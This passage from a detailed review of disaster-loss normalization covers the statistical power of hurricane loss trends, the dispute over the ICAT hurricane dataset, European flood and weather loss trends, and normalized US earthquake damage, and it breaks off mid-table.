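Normalized losses help show whether social change is large enough to explain the rise in recorded damage. If coastal growth had been too small, a strong upward trend would have remained after normalization. None did, so growth alone could account for the rise. The climate may still have contributed, since stronger buildings and better defences could have hidden a worsening hazard.

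### How large a change the tests could miss

Finding no significant trend doesn't show that the trend is zero, because the data may vary too much for the test to detect a real change. This is a serious problem for hurricane losses because landfalls are rare.

A rough calculation shows how much landfalls could have increased without a clear signal. The 206 landfalls can be split into two 59-year halves, 1900–1958 and 1959–2017. If storms arrive at random and the underlying rate never changed, the standard deviation of the difference between the halves is the square root of 206, or about 14 landfalls. A difference is usually called significant when it is about twice the standard deviation, or 28 landfalls here. That would require about 89 landfalls in the first half and 117 in the second, an increase of over 30%.

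Major hurricanes are rarer still, with only 70 landfalls. By the same reasoning, the two halves of the record would have to differ by about 16 landfalls for the test to detect a change, for example 27 in the first half and 43 in the second, an increase of roughly 60%. Even if the true increase were that large, the test would miss it about half the time. Major hurricanes cause over 80% of normalized losses, so a much smaller increase would still matter a great deal to insurers.

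Losses are even harder to test for a trend because they vary more from year to year than the number of storms does. In Pielke (2009), average annual damage is $11.3 billion and the median is $1.2 billion, so in half of all years damage is no more than about a tenth of the average. In the 2018 dataset, one year in five has no losses, while 1926 has $244 billion.

The timing of one storm can change the apparent trend, even with no difference in climate. Weinkle and colleagues' population method gives the 1926 Great Miami hurricane a normalized loss of $236 billion. If it had struck in 2016 instead, the average annual loss would fall by $4 billion for the first half of the record and rise by the same amount for the second half. The gap between the two averages would shift by $8 billion, about half the average annual loss over the whole record.

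Trends over short periods are especially misleading. Loehle compared hurricane records with simulated ones in which storms arrived at random at a constant underlying rate. Short stretches of the simulated records often had trends that were due only to chance. In the real record, the number of major Atlantic hurricanes fell significantly from 1950 to 1989 but had no trend from 1950 to 2018.

The trend in normalized losses depends on the start year. A series that starts in the quiet 1970s will probably rise, while one that starts with the 1926 hurricane will probably fall. Using the full record reduces this problem but includes the years with the least reliable damage reports.

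The flat series is therefore good evidence against a very large increase in the damage hurricanes would do at constant exposure, but weak evidence against a modest increase. Researchers could show which trends they have ruled out by publishing the range of trends consistent with the data alongside the test result.

### Why Muller and colleagues fit no trend line

Muller and colleagues updated the hurricane series to 2022 but chose not to test it for a trend, mainly because the source of the damage figures changed in 1980. Klotzbach co-authored both this study and the 2018 normalization, so the decision did not come from a group hostile to the earlier work.

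Fuller counting of losses in later years could by itself create a trend. Suppose it raised every loss from 1980 onward by half, while the storms stayed the same. A trend line fitted to the logarithms of the losses from 1900 to 2022 would then rise by about 0.45% a year, or around 70% over the whole period.

Weinkle and colleagues left out the newer federal figures to avoid this problem, but their sources also changed. They used the National Hurricane Center for 1900–1924 and 1996–2014, the weather journal for 1925–1995, and the insurance-industry firms Swiss Re and Aon Benfield for 2015–2017.

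A change can also occur within one source. The 2006 draft cites a National Hurricane Center official who said that since at least 1987, the center had often estimated total damage by doubling the insured loss. Pielke, Landsea and their co-authors describe this as a guideline that forecasters adjusted for each storm. It could still produce a bias if the ratio of total to insured loss changed, for instance because more of the damage came from flooding, which many policies exclude. The draft defends the record by citing research on a similar federal flood database. Separate estimates for the same large flood differed by up to 40%, but the researchers found no sign that the errors grew or shrank over time.

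The changes in accounting make losses since the 2018 study hard to interpret. Five of the 50 costliest storms in Muller and colleagues' ranking struck between 2018 and 2022: Florence, Michael, Laura, Ida and Ian. Their normalized losses total about $286 billion, or $57 billion a year, compared with about $24 billion a year since 1900 for all 50 storms. Adding these five storms to the 2018 series would make recent losses look higher, but some of the difference could come from the more complete damage figures. Five years is also a very short period for such rare events.

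Muller and colleagues argue that trends in the losses should also be distrusted because small differences in a storm or in how defences perform can greatly change its cost. If the New Orleans levees had held against Katrina, the same winds would have caused a much smaller loss, so even perfect accounting would not make losses a consistent measure of the hazard.

### A review of 54 studies

Pielke's review, *Economic ‘normalisation’ of disaster losses 1998–2020*, covers more than US hurricanes and finds "little evidence" that human-caused climate change accounts for any part of the long-term rise in global disaster losses. Pielke considers this consistent with recent assessments by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research.

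He selected studies more strictly than the IPCC, leaving out some that an IPCC chapter had counted as normalizations. He reports that the chapter's lead authors confirmed they had used the term less precisely. He also excluded a study included in Laurens Bouwer's 2019 review because it did not normalize losses. These exclusions are sensible in a review of what normalization has found, but such a review can't settle whether climate change has increased disaster costs, since other methods also bear on that question.

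The number 54 also makes the evidence look more independent than it is. Pielke co-wrote all three US hurricane studies in the table, and they share many of the same damage figures, so an error in an early loss could affect all of them. This doesn't make them wrong, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate records would be.

Pielke also judges the studies by comparing their results with weather records. He writes that in regions with broad exposure, an unbiased normalization will match the trend in the relevant extreme events. As with hurricanes, this test could lead a reviewer to discount a rise in losses caused by something the weather records don't capture. Botzen, Estrada and Tol disputed the review in a reply.

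Even if the review's conclusion is right for the global total, it may not hold for every country. The review notes that wealthy regions dominate global losses. A worsening hazard in a poor country could therefore do great harm there but have almost no effect on the global total, even if every loss were recorded.

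## Studies that find a rise, and the dispute over their data

Several studies have found that US hurricane damage rose even after adjustment for growth. Compared with studies that found no trend, they measure growth differently, give storms different weights, or start from different loss figures. Any of these choices can create a false rise or reveal a real one that other methods miss.

### Dividing by national GDP

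The simplest adjustment is to divide each storm's damage by the size of the national economy. The Yale economist Nordhaus (2006), in *The Economics of Hurricanes in the United States*, did this for 142 hurricanes, most of them since 1933, and fitted an equation to the results:

ln(damage ÷ GDP) = constant + 7.3 × ln(wind speed) + 0.029 × year

The last term is an increase of 2.9% a year. The equation accounts for wind speed, so stronger winds can't explain this increase. Nordhaus interpreted it as growing vulnerability. He estimated that about 1.5 percentage points came from known changes such as rising seas and the growth of Florida, whose share of the US economy had increased by around 2% a year.

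A 2010 update of the study put the rise at 3.1% a year since 1900. *How sensitive are US hurricane damages to climate?* (Bouwer and Botzen, 2011) repeated the analysis with loss data that accounted better for growth in the property exposed to hurricanes, and found no upward trend.

Later figures from Willoughby and colleagues also suggest that much of the GDP-based rise comes from coastal growth. Between 1900 and 2022, nominal hurricane damage grew about 2.7 percentage points a year faster than GDP, while losses normalized with county populations rose only 1.06% a year. Florida's population grew 3.43% a year from 1900 to 2020, compared with 1.35% for the whole country, and dividing damage by national GDP does not account for this difference.

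### When losses grow more slowly than exposure

Adding local population does not settle how much losses should rise as a place grows. The elasticity is the percentage by which losses rise when exposure rises by one per cent. Both standard formulas assume an elasticity of one, so ten times as much property means ten times the loss. A more general adjustment, after correcting for inflation, is:

normalized loss = original loss × (growth in exposure)^elasticity

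Suppose exposure has grown tenfold over a century. With an elasticity of 0.8, a loss from the start of that century is multiplied by 10^0.8, or 6.3, instead of 10, so the normalized loss is 37% smaller. A normalized loss from halfway through the century is 21% smaller, and one from this year does not change. A series that was flat with an elasticity of one now rises by about 0.46% a year. An elasticity above one would make it fall.

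The effect is larger where growth has been faster. The 1921 Tampa Bay hurricane's normalized loss of $7.3 billion is about 170 times its inflation-adjusted loss. With an elasticity of 0.8, the multiplier would be 61 and the normalized loss about $2.6 billion.

An elasticity below one is plausible because places often build more sturdily as they become richer. New suburbs may also be farther from the shore than the old town, so a county's property can double without doubling the amount a storm surge can reach. But growth can push people into more dangerous places, which would raise the elasticity.

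Estrada, Botzen and Tol (2015), in *Economic losses from US hurricanes consistent with an influence from climate change*, estimated the relationship between growth and losses statistically instead of assuming it. They found an upward trend from 1900 to 2005 that the usual measures of social and economic change could not explain. By their estimate, climate change could account for $2 billion to $14 billion of the losses in 2005, or 2–12% of that year's normalized total. According to McSweeney (2015), in *Climate change adding to hurricane damage costs, study suggests*, Estrada told the website Carbon Brief that growth in wealth and population still explained most of the increase.

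Estimating the elasticity introduces a different problem, because wealth, population and global temperature all rose over the century and a regression cannot easily separate their effects. County figures are also a rough measure of the property that a storm hit, and random errors of this kind tend to make the estimated elasticity too low. The losses left after adjusting for exposure would then rise even if hurricanes had not changed. Richard Katz, a statistician who has studied hurricane damage, raised this concern with McSweeney, asking whether the remaining trend reflected climate change or "just a failure to adequately capture this relationship."

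Comparing storms from the same few years would help, because some storms hit counties with far more property than others did. But rich and poor counties may differ in other ways, so the comparison might not show how losses change as a single county grows richer.

Estrada and his colleagues support their interpretation with evidence that Atlantic hurricanes became more numerous and intense, and that more storms caused recorded losses in the United States. Neither piece of evidence is decisive, because storms that stay at sea cause no US damage, and the early counts of damaging storms are too low since many small ones went unrecorded. The climate scientist Friederike Otto told Carbon Brief that a trend consistent with warming does not show that warming caused the losses.

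Pielke responds to statistical studies like this one by checking them against landfalls, as in *Economic ‘normalisation’ of disaster losses 1998–2020*. US landfalls show no clear increase, so he would take a rise in adjusted losses as a sign that the adjustment is wrong. In *Methodological issues in natural disaster loss normalisation studies*, Botzen, Estrada and Tol (2021) replied that the standard approach is flawed in assuming an elasticity of one, and rejected his argument that the statistical studies are biased.

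The landfall comparison is a fair objection to a large unexplained rise, but it can't show that the elasticity is one, because landfall counts don't measure changes in rain, surge or building strength.

### Area of total destruction

Aslak Grinsted, a climate scientist at the University of Copenhagen, and his colleagues proposed a measure in 2019 that does not depend on today's property values. The area of total destruction is the land area that would have to be wholly destroyed to account for a storm's recorded loss. In its simplest form:

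area of total destruction = recorded loss ÷ property value per square mile at the time

A hurricane that caused $50 billion of damage in a city with $1 billion of property per square mile would have an area of total destruction of 50 square miles. So would a hurricane that caused $500 million of damage on a rural coast with $10 million of property per square mile, even though the city storm's damage would be 100 times as large in dollars.

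Multiplying the area by today's property value per square mile would turn it back into a normalized loss. Grinsted's method omits this step, so a storm does not count for more because the place it hit later became a large city. The 1926 Miami hurricane dominates the dollar series partly because Miami grew. Omitting present-day wealth reduces the differences between storms that come only from where they landed, which should make a change in the storms easier to detect. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Climate change resulting in bigger and more destructive hurricanes in the USA*, the uneven concentration of wealth had hidden the effect of climate change in earlier studies.

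The team studied 247 storms that had hit the United States since 1900. The largest tenth, with areas above 467 square miles, had become 3.3 times as frequent over a century, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hurricanes that cause major destruction are becoming more frequent, study says*. Eight of the 20 largest areas came from storms in the most recent 16 years, compared with about three if they had been spread evenly over the whole period. The average area was 159 square miles. Harvey had the largest, at 4,570 square miles, and Katrina had 2,942.

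Willoughby and colleagues describe the increase as statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain because the top tenth contains only about 25 storms. A rough calculation from that number alone gives a 95% range from almost no increase to an elevenfold one. This range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the storms as independent and damaging hurricanes tend to cluster in certain decades.

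The area measure also shares some of normalization's weaknesses. It assumes that loss is proportional to local property, ignores changes in building strength, and depends on the recorded loss. Harvey's area would fall to about 2,200 square miles if the calculation used Weinkle and colleagues' loss figure of $60 billion instead of the official $125 billion. Harvey would still be far above the cutoff for the top tenth, but a storm closer to the cutoff could fall below it.

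Measuring damage against the wealth of its own time does not always produce a rise. When *Modeling for seasonal marked point processes* (2015) divided each hurricane's recorded damage by the price level, wealth and population at the time, the upward trend disappeared, as it did with ordinary normalization. That analysis predates Harvey and compares damage across decades, while Grinsted's main result concerns the frequency of the largest storms. Both results can be right if the largest storms became more common and the rest did not.

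Other hurricane researchers disagreed about Grinsted's result. Philip Klotzbach told the Los Angeles Times that he saw no increase in the most powerful US storms when he ranked them by barometric pressure. Jim Kossin of NOAA thought the result was consistent with an increase in slow-moving storms. Slow storms can drop a huge amount of rain on one place, as Harvey did, without having especially low pressure, so Klotzbach's evidence does not rule out Kossin's explanation.

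### Five-year totals and the costliest storms

Willoughby and colleagues returned to ordinary normalized losses and found that five-year totals rose 1.06% a year, which compounds to a factor of 3.6 between 1900 and 2022. When they fitted a trend to individual storms, losses per storm fell at almost the same rate, but mainly because small storms are missing from the early record.

To test the rise, the researchers shuffled the 25 totals into random order 5,000 times and counted how often the trend was larger than the real one. The p value was 0.059, which means that random ordering would produce a trend this strong about 6% of the time if there were no underlying trend. A standard test gave 0.061. Both values are above the usual 5% threshold for significance. The researchers describe their result as a 1-in-17 probability that the growth was due to chance, which a p value does not measure.

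The trend does not depend much on the last few years. Ending the series in 2017 also gives a rise of about 1% a year, and ending it in 2021, before Hurricane Ian, gives 0.94%, with a p value of 0.092. The researchers describe the series as a set of jumps and lulls, with the overall increase largely due to the years after 1999.

They also looked at the 20 costliest storms, which caused about two-thirds of all normalized damage. Ten struck in the 100 years from 1900 to 1999, and the other ten in the 23 years from 2000 to 2022. Ranking storms is less sensitive to errors than adding up their losses, since a mistake in the estimate for the 1926 Miami hurricane would change the result only if it moved the storm off the list.

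### Slow swings in Atlantic temperature

The concentration of costly storms after 1999 could partly reflect the Atlantic multidecadal oscillation, a slow swing in the temperature of the North Atlantic. In its warm phases, winds at different heights differ less in speed and direction, which helps hurricanes form and strengthen because large differences tend to tear storms apart. The Atlantic has been in a warm phase since 1995, so all the years after 1999 were favorable to hurricanes, while more than half of the twentieth century was not.

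Willoughby and colleagues divided the 20 costliest storms by phase:

| Period | Years | Storms | Storms expected if every year had the same chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm years, 2000–2022 | 23 | 10 | 3.7 |
| Warm years, 1900–1999 | 44 | 8 | 7.2 |
| Cool years, 1900–1999 | 56 | 2 | 9.1 |

Costly storms were more than twice as frequent in the recent warm years as in earlier warm years. The researchers report a probability of 0.002 for ten or more such storms in the recent period, but they calculated it by assuming that every year since 1900 had the same chance of a costly storm. The cool years did not fit that assumption, so the low probability reflects the Atlantic's swing between warm and cool years as well as any effect of warming.

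Comparing only the warm years is a fairer test of whether something else has changed. Of the 18 costliest storms that struck in warm years, ten came in the most recent 23 of the 67 warm years. If every warm year had the same chance, ten or more would fall in that period about 5% of the time. This calculation, which is not in the paper, leaves some evidence of a change, but much weaker evidence than the published value of 0.002. The researchers also chose 2000 as the dividing line after seeing the data, as a compromise between 1995, when the warm phase began, and 2004, when damaging storms became noticeably more common.

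The swing could also explain why short series often show a rise. Bouwer, in *Loss and Damage from Climate Change*, lists a US study by Schmidt and colleagues that found an increase since 1970 but no trend since 1950. A series from 1970 begins in the cool phase and ends in the warm one, while one from 1950 has warm years at both ends.

Scientists disagree about what causes the swing and whether it is a natural cycle. Tree rings suggest that it has recurred for five centuries, but some climate models don't produce it, and some researchers attribute most of the recent pattern to natural and human-made particles in the air. If pollution cooled the Atlantic in the 1970s and 1980s, cleaner air partly caused the return of damaging hurricanes, and there may be no natural cool phase ahead to reduce losses. The damage record covers too few swings to settle the question.

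### The quarrel over the ICAT dataset

Grinsted used loss figures from an online tool run by the insurer ICAT, as did Willoughby and colleagues. Pielke helped set up the tool with a former student, using the normalized losses his group published in 2008. Pielke says that people at the company later changed the data without documenting the changes, and that they replaced the losses from 1980 onward with figures from NOAA's list of billion-dollar disasters. The tool has since gone offline.

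Pielke's main objection is that NOAA's broader figures are not comparable with the older ones. For example, they include payments from the federal flood insurance program, which Congress created in 1968, so a hurricane in 1938 could not have produced any. He compared ICAT's unadjusted losses with the older official totals and found that ICAT's were 12% higher for 1900–1979 and 41% higher for 1980–2017. He also counted 247 loss estimates in the ICAT data but only 197 official ones, and could not find where the other 50 came from.

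Pielke concluded that this break in the data "fully explains" the rise that Willoughby and colleagues found. The effect appears smaller in his own totals, where ICAT's losses are about 26% higher relative to the official ones after 1980 than before. If that applied evenly to all storms, it would add about 0.26% a year to the trend, a quarter of the 1.06%. The real effect is probably larger, because Katrina and Harvey, whose losses differ greatly between the datasets, came late in the record.

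In February 2024, Pielke asked the journal PNAS to retract Grinsted's paper, but it refused. Pielke recounts in *A THB Follow Up* that a reviewer said the paper's conclusions did not depend on the ICAT data because Grinsted's team had repeated the analysis with other datasets. Pielke replied that those datasets were subsets of ICAT's and that PNAS had not examined the data. Kerry Emanuel, the MIT hurricane scientist who edited the paper, told Pielke he agreed with the journal.

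Repeating an analysis on other data is a good defense only if those data start from different losses. If Pielke is right that the other datasets were subsets of the original, the checks could show that the result did not depend on a few storms, but not that it held despite a change in how officials counted damage. PNAS could have addressed this by asking for the same analysis using the loss data from Weinkle and colleagues.

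The argument moved to the *Journal of Applied Meteorology and Climatology* in 2025, when Pielke published a comment there calling for the retraction of papers that relied on the ICAT data. He had first posted the comment as Pielke (2024), *Do Not Use the ICAT Hurricane Loss “Dataset”*. In their *Reply to Pielke (2025)*, Willoughby and colleagues pointed out that he had once recommended the ICAT database. They defended NOAA's damage figures and criticized the loss values that Weinkle and colleagues had filled in for storms with no recorded damage.

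They also repeated their analysis with Weinkle and colleagues' data. The five-year totals still rose by about 0.6% a year, but the rise was not statistically significant. The increase in the frequency of the costliest storms remained significant. In their original paper, that increase was significant for lists of the 15 to 40 costliest storms, but not for the top ten.

Pielke was right in his main criticism that a long series should not switch to a broader definition of damage partway through, and that researchers should not rely on data whose changes nobody can trace. But calling the dataset "fake" goes too far, because its figures for Katrina, Harvey and Irma match the official estimates. At the end of the year, *Top Five Climate Science Scandals 2025* (Pielke, 2025) still listed the continued use of the ICAT data among the worst scandals in climate science.

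### How different the two trends are

Comparing the uncertainty around each estimate is more informative than simply contrasting a rise of 1.06% a year (with a p value near the usual threshold) and a nonsignificant rise of 0.6%. Willoughby and colleagues did not publish 95% intervals, but their p values are enough to estimate them.

With 25 five-year totals, a p value of 0.061 means the trend is about 1.97 standard errors from zero, so the standard error is 1.06 ÷ 1.97, or 0.54 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about 2.07 standard errors, or 1.1 points, in each direction. The same method gives an interval for the 0.656% trend (p = 0.23) that the original paper reports for Weinkle and colleagues' data.

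| Loss data | Trend per year | p value | Approximate 95% interval per year | Implied change over 122 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAT, extended to 2022 | 1.06% | 0.06 | −0.1% to 2.2% | 0.9 to 14 times |
| Weinkle and colleagues | 0.66% | 0.23 | −0.4% to 1.8% | 0.6 to 9 times |

The intervals in the table are approximate and derived only from the published p values. They treat each five-year period as independent, so slow swings in the Atlantic probably make the true uncertainty larger.

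The intervals overlap almost completely. Both include a trend of zero and a rise large enough to multiply damage several times, so the ICAT result is not proof of a rise, nor is the Weinkle result proof that there was none.

The choice of data can still matter despite the overlap. The two datasets contain mostly the same storms, so luck in where and when hurricanes struck affects both trends in much the same way. The 0.4-point difference between them probably comes mainly from the recorded losses and the choice of storms. But the uncertainty from the storms themselves is 1.1 points in either direction, so the trend would remain unclear even if researchers agreed perfectly about past losses.

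The expected effect of warming is also small compared with this uncertainty. Nordhaus cites studies in which each degree Celsius of sea warming raises the maximum wind speed by 3.5% to 5.5%, and estimates that damage rises with about the eighth power of wind speed. One degree of warming would then raise damage by roughly 30% to 50%, or 0.2% to 0.4% a year over 122 years. Nordhaus estimated that rising seas had recently added another 0.25% a year, which would bring the total to about half a percent a year.

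A trend of half a percent a year is well within both intervals. With losses as variable as those since 1900, it would take about 200 years of records for such a trend to have a 50 percent chance of reaching significance. *Global Warming Effects on US Hurricane Damage* (2012) similarly warns that an effect visible across the whole Atlantic may not show up in damage figures, which depend on a few intense storms reaching land. If these estimates are roughly right, warming could have raised hurricane damage considerably without producing a detectable trend, but stronger winds and higher seas could explain only part of a 3.6-fold rise.

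### How official assessments used the studies

The IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report summarized the results of nine normalization studies in a table, as Pielke notes in *Climate Change and Disaster Losses*. In Sapir's *The Roots of Public Mistrust* (2024), Pielke complains that later assessments, by both the IPCC and the US National Climate Assessment, gave too much prominence to Grinsted's 2019 paper. By his count, it was the only normalization study of its kind that had found a rise and attributed it to human-caused climate change.

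That count depends on what qualifies as normalization. Estrada and his colleagues also linked a rise to warming, though more cautiously, using regression instead of a standard normalization. An assessment can reasonably highlight a new method that might detect something older methods missed. But it should also tell readers that most studies of the same hurricanes found no trend, and that the new result depended on disputed loss data.

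According to Pielke, the Fifth US National Climate Assessment also used NOAA's billion-dollar disaster list to support a key message that extreme events were becoming more frequent and severe. NOAA does not adjust the list for growth in property. If the recent losses in the ICAT data did come from the same NOAA source, Grinsted's study and the disaster list are not fully independent evidence.

A 2025 draft review from the US Department of Energy was more skeptical of trends in extreme weather. Emanuel (2025), in *Critique of Chapter 6 “Extreme Weather” in the DOE review*, agreed with the draft that detecting a response to climate change in short hurricane records is extremely difficult, if not impossible. He objected that most of the chapter nevertheless looked for such trends, including some that theory had never predicted, and neglected others that theory had predicted.

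## Floods, windstorms and earthquakes in other regions

Researchers can use other hazards to test normalization in ways that US hurricanes don't allow. A flood damages low-lying land and leaves the rest of a county dry, so normalizing flood losses requires exposure data for areas smaller than a county. Earthquakes are a useful comparison because researchers don't expect a warmer climate to make them more frequent. Any trend in normalized earthquake losses must therefore have another cause.

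### Mapping exposure to floods since 1870

Less than 10% of Europe's land is at risk of river or coastal flooding. People may build there faster or slower than elsewhere, so national growth can be a poor guide to how much property a flood would reach today. For this reason, in *Trends in flood losses in Europe over the past 150 years*, Paprotny, Sebastian and colleagues (2018) estimated the population, GDP and wealth of every 100-metre square in 37 countries back to 1870. The 2017 study of flood deaths discussed earlier was an early version of this paper.

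They worked backwards from detailed maps for 2011 and 2012. They took totals for each of 1,353 regions from historical statistics and spread them over the map squares using simple rules. If a region once had fewer city dwellers, for example, they emptied the urban squares farthest from the center first. The results matched historical population densities in 19 cities reasonably well.

The researchers also compiled a database of 1,564 damaging floods from 1870 to 2016, called HANZE (Historical Analysis of Natural Hazards in Europe). Few records show exactly which land was under water, so for each flood they took the affected regions and counted only the land that a once-in-a-century flood could reach if there were no defences.

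The North Sea flood of 1953 killed 1,835 people in the Netherlands and caused €4.8 billion of damage in 2011 prices. By 2011, the population of the flooded area had grown by 60% and its wealth by 636%. Multiplying the deaths by 1.6 and the damage by about 7.4 gives normalized losses of roughly 2,930 deaths and €35.5 billion. Like the hurricane formulas, this calculation assumes constant vulnerability, which is a poor assumption for the Dutch coast because the government built large storm barriers there after 1953.

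The table shows the trends that Paprotny and colleagues found in Europe's yearly flood losses, in per cent a year up to 2016. Where there are two figures, the first is based on wealth and the second on GDP. An asterisk marks a statistically significant trend.

| Start year | Adjusted for inflation only | Normalized | Normalized, with missing losses filled in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1870 | 3.0* | 1.5* / 1.4* | 0.2 / −0.1 |
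| 1900 | 2.8* | 1.0 / 0.9 | 0.2 / 0.3 |
| 1930 | 2.4* | −0.1 / 0.3 | −0.5 / 0.0 |
| 1950 | 1.3 | −2.6* / −1.8 | −2.3* / −1.5* |
| 1970 | 1.3 | −1.6 / −0.6 | −1.2 / −0.3 |

Over 146 years, growth of 3% a year multiplies losses about 75-fold, while growth of 1.5% a year multiplies them about ninefold. Normalization therefore removes most of the rise since 1870. The remaining rise is not statistically significant if the series starts in 1900 or 1930. Normalized losses have fallen since 1950.

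### Filling in the missing losses

Even the ninefold rise may be mostly due to incomplete records. HANZE had a death toll for 99% of its floods but a monetary loss for only 36%. If missing monetary losses are more common in the early decades, losses will appear to grow.

Paprotny and colleagues estimated missing losses from the recorded impacts. They expressed each impact as a share of what the flood could have harmed, such as deaths as a share of the people in the footprint. They then ranked the floods on each measure and fitted a copula, a formula for how closely the ranks on one measure follow the ranks on another. For a flood with a known death toll but no recorded loss, the copula gives a range of plausible loss shares. The researchers drew 10,000 loss shares from this range and multiplied their average by the value of the property in the footprint. They also included the spread of the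 10,000 shares in their significance tests, which accounts for uncertainty that filling every gap with a median would hide.

With the gaps filled, the trend since 1870 drops to between −0.1% and 0.2% a year. This result depends on the link between deaths and damage staying the same for a century and a half, which is doubtful because normalized deaths have fallen by 4.7% a year since 1950 and normalized losses by only about 2%. An early flood probably killed more people for each euro of damage than a recent one did, so estimating its damage from its death toll would overstate it. The true trend since 1870 may lie between the filled and unfilled results.

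Floods missing from the database altogether need a separate correction. The number of floods in the most severe fifth grew by only 0.3% a year, compared with 2% in the least severe fifth. Paprotny and colleagues took this as a sign that many small early floods went unrecorded. They assumed the mix of small and large floods had always been what it has been since 1990, and scaled up the earlier counts of smaller floods to match. After this correction, financial losses decline over the whole period, although losses normalized by wealth peak in the mid-twentieth century.

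The assumption of a constant mix of small and large floods could be wrong. In a 2025 study of European floods, Paprotny and colleagues found that better flood protection had reduced the impact of small floods more than large ones. Small floods may therefore have made up a larger share of damaging floods in the past, in which case the correction adds too few of them.

### What a larger database changed

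Paprotny, Terefenko and Śledziowski (2024), in *HANZE v2.1*, expanded the database to 2,521 floods in 42 countries, using 828 sources instead of 307. They added 986 floods, removed 29 and revised 698. The additions were concentrated in recent decades:

| Period | Floods in the first version | Floods in version 2.1 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1870–1949 | 414 | 484 | 17% |
| 1950–1989 | 541 | 847 | 57% |
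| 1990–2016 | 609 | 1,063 | 75% |

In the first version, the number of floods per year was 4.4 times as high in 1990–2016 as in 1870–1949, and in the larger version it is 6.5 times as high. The more thorough search made floods appear to have increased faster because recent floods are easier to find.

The new floods also show that the record since 1990 was far from complete, contrary to what the 2018 study assumed. Most of them are not from the six Balkan countries that the first version left out, which account for 192 new floods across all periods. The corrected trend may not change much if the newly found floods were mostly small, because the correction would then have to add more small floods to every period. Confirming this would require repeating the calculation, which the 2024 paper does not do. It estimates that the first version missed 46% of floods since 1870, but that missing figures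 for known floods were a bigger problem for the total impact.

The work on sources also revealed some very large errors in other databases. EM-DAT, the global disaster database, lists 1.3 million people as affected by a flood in Genoa in 1970, which is more than the entire population of the province. HANZE lists 2,200. For about 40% of the European floods with an economic loss in EM-DAT, HANZE gives a different figure. HANZE is still being updated, and a test version, PIK's *HANZE database of historical flood impacts in Europe, 1870-2025* (2025), contains 2,687 floods.

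The 2025 study combined version 2.1 with computer models of rivers and coasts. Flood losses nearly doubled, from €37 billion in the 1950s to €71 billion in the 2010s, but fell by about two-thirds as a share of GDP. Compared with 1950 conditions, population and economic growth almost quadrupled losses from the floods studied, while lower vulnerability cut them by 63%. Long-term changes in climate, natural and human-caused combined, raised them by 8%, too little to detect in a normalized series.

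### Europe's recent losses: rising or flat?

Two recent analyses of European weather losses reach opposite conclusions from related data. The European Environment Agency's *Economic losses from weather- and climate-related extremes in Europe* puts total EU losses for 1980–2024 at €822 billion in 2024 prices and finds that losses are rising. The agency averaged the losses over successive 30-year periods and fitted a line through the averages, which rose by 54% between 2009 and 2024. It adjusted for inflation but not for growth in property.

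In *Europe's Weather Losses Keep Climbing*, Pielke (2026) used the agency's loss data for 38 countries from 1990 to 2024. When he multiplied each year's loss by the growth in GDP between that year and 2024, the upward trend in losses disappeared.

The agency's averages give a rough idea of how much the GDP adjustment matters. Pielke reports that the combined economy of the 38 countries more than doubled over the period, after adjusting for inflation. The last column of the table is based on an assumed EU growth rate of 2% a year, which would double the economy in 35 years.

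| Period | Average EU loss per year, € billion in 2024 prices | Scaled to the 2024 economy, € billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1980–1989 | 8.6 | 19 |
| 1990–1999 | 14.9 | 27 |
| 2000–2009 | 16.5 | 24 |
| 2010–2019 | 19.7 | 24 |
| 2020–2024 | 44.9 | 47 |

From the 1990s to the 2010s, losses rose by about a third before the adjustment and fell slightly after it, so economic growth can explain the whole increase. Between the 1990s and 2020–2024, losses tripled before the adjustment and still rose about 1.7-fold after it, so growth cannot explain all of this rise. If the EU grew by less than 2% a year, growth would explain even less of it.

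The trend also depends on the start year. Losses were lowest in the 1980s, even after scaling, so a series that begins in 1980 rises more than one that begins in 1990. Starting in 1990 also puts two of the worst years, 1990 and 1999, in the first decade. Poorer records may partly explain the low figure for the 1980s.

The choice of countries matters much less. Germany, France, Italy and Spain, all EU members, account for about 58% of Pielke's normalized losses. He also normalized each country's losses by its own GDP growth, in case fast-growing economies had distorted the total, and got nearly the same result.

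The two analyses probably differ in their loss figures as well. Pielke puts the losses of 2021 at about 0.25% of GDP. The agency's figure for the EU alone that year is €65.2 billion, which would be 0.25% of a €26 trillion economy, but the EU's economy is only about €18 trillion and the other eleven countries add a few trillion more. His series therefore seems to use a lower loss for 2021 or a larger GDP figure, and either would help flatten the trend.

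The disagreement is therefore mainly about 2021 to 2024, which are four of the five costliest years in the agency's record. Floods were severe in most of them. According to the 2025 study by Paprotny and colleagues, 2021 was probably Europe's costliest flood year relative to GDP since 1966. But they describe 2022 as one of the mildest flood years since 1950, while the agency recorded €57.7 billion of losses that year. Heat and drought probably caused much of that total. Losses from heat and drought are harder to count than damage to flooded houses, so the record may be missing more of the losses from earlier hot years. Four years are also too few to show whether European weather has become more costly relative to the economy, especially when 1% of events cause 37% of the losses.

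### Windstorms, floods and the limits of national GDP

Scaling by national GDP suits windstorms better than floods. A winter storm can cross several countries and damage roofs almost everywhere on its path, so national GDP growth is a fair measure of growth in the property exposed to it. Storms account for about 27% of EU losses since 1980. José Barredo's 2010 study, which Pielke summarizes, found no upward trend in normalized European windstorm losses between 1970 and 2008, consistent with the lack of a clear trend in the storms themselves.

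Scaling flood losses by national GDP can remove too much or too little of their growth. Paprotny and colleagues (2018) checked their results against Polish government statistics for 1947 to 2006. The official losses grew by 3.9% a year after inflation, and by 1.9% after scaling by national GDP. In HANZE, Polish losses grew by 4.2% a year, and by 2.8% after adjusting for growth on the flood-prone land and filling in missing losses. The local adjustment removed 1.4 percentage points and the national one 2.0, which suggests that flood-prone property in Poland grew more slowly than the economy. The filled-in losses could account for some of the difference.

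### Earthquakes as a comparison case

Vranes and Pielke (2009), in *Normalized Earthquake Damage and Fatalities in the United States*, applied the Pielke-Landsea method to 80 earthquakes from 1900 to 2005. They added a factor for vulnerability, with assumed annual declines of 0%, 1% or 2%. The 1964 Alaska earthquake caused $540 million of damage. Multiplying by 5.07 for inflation, 2.44 for wealth and 2.54 for population gives a normalized loss of $16.9 billion for 2005. If vulnerability fell by 1% a year, the loss is $11.2 billion.

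For the San Francisco earthquake of 1906, the assumptions matter far more:

| Counties used for population growth | Growth factor | No change in vulnerability | 1% decline a year | 2% decline a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco only | 1.91 | $68 billion | $25 billion | $9 billion |
| Six Bay Area counties | 8.02 | $284 billion | $105 billion | $38 billion |
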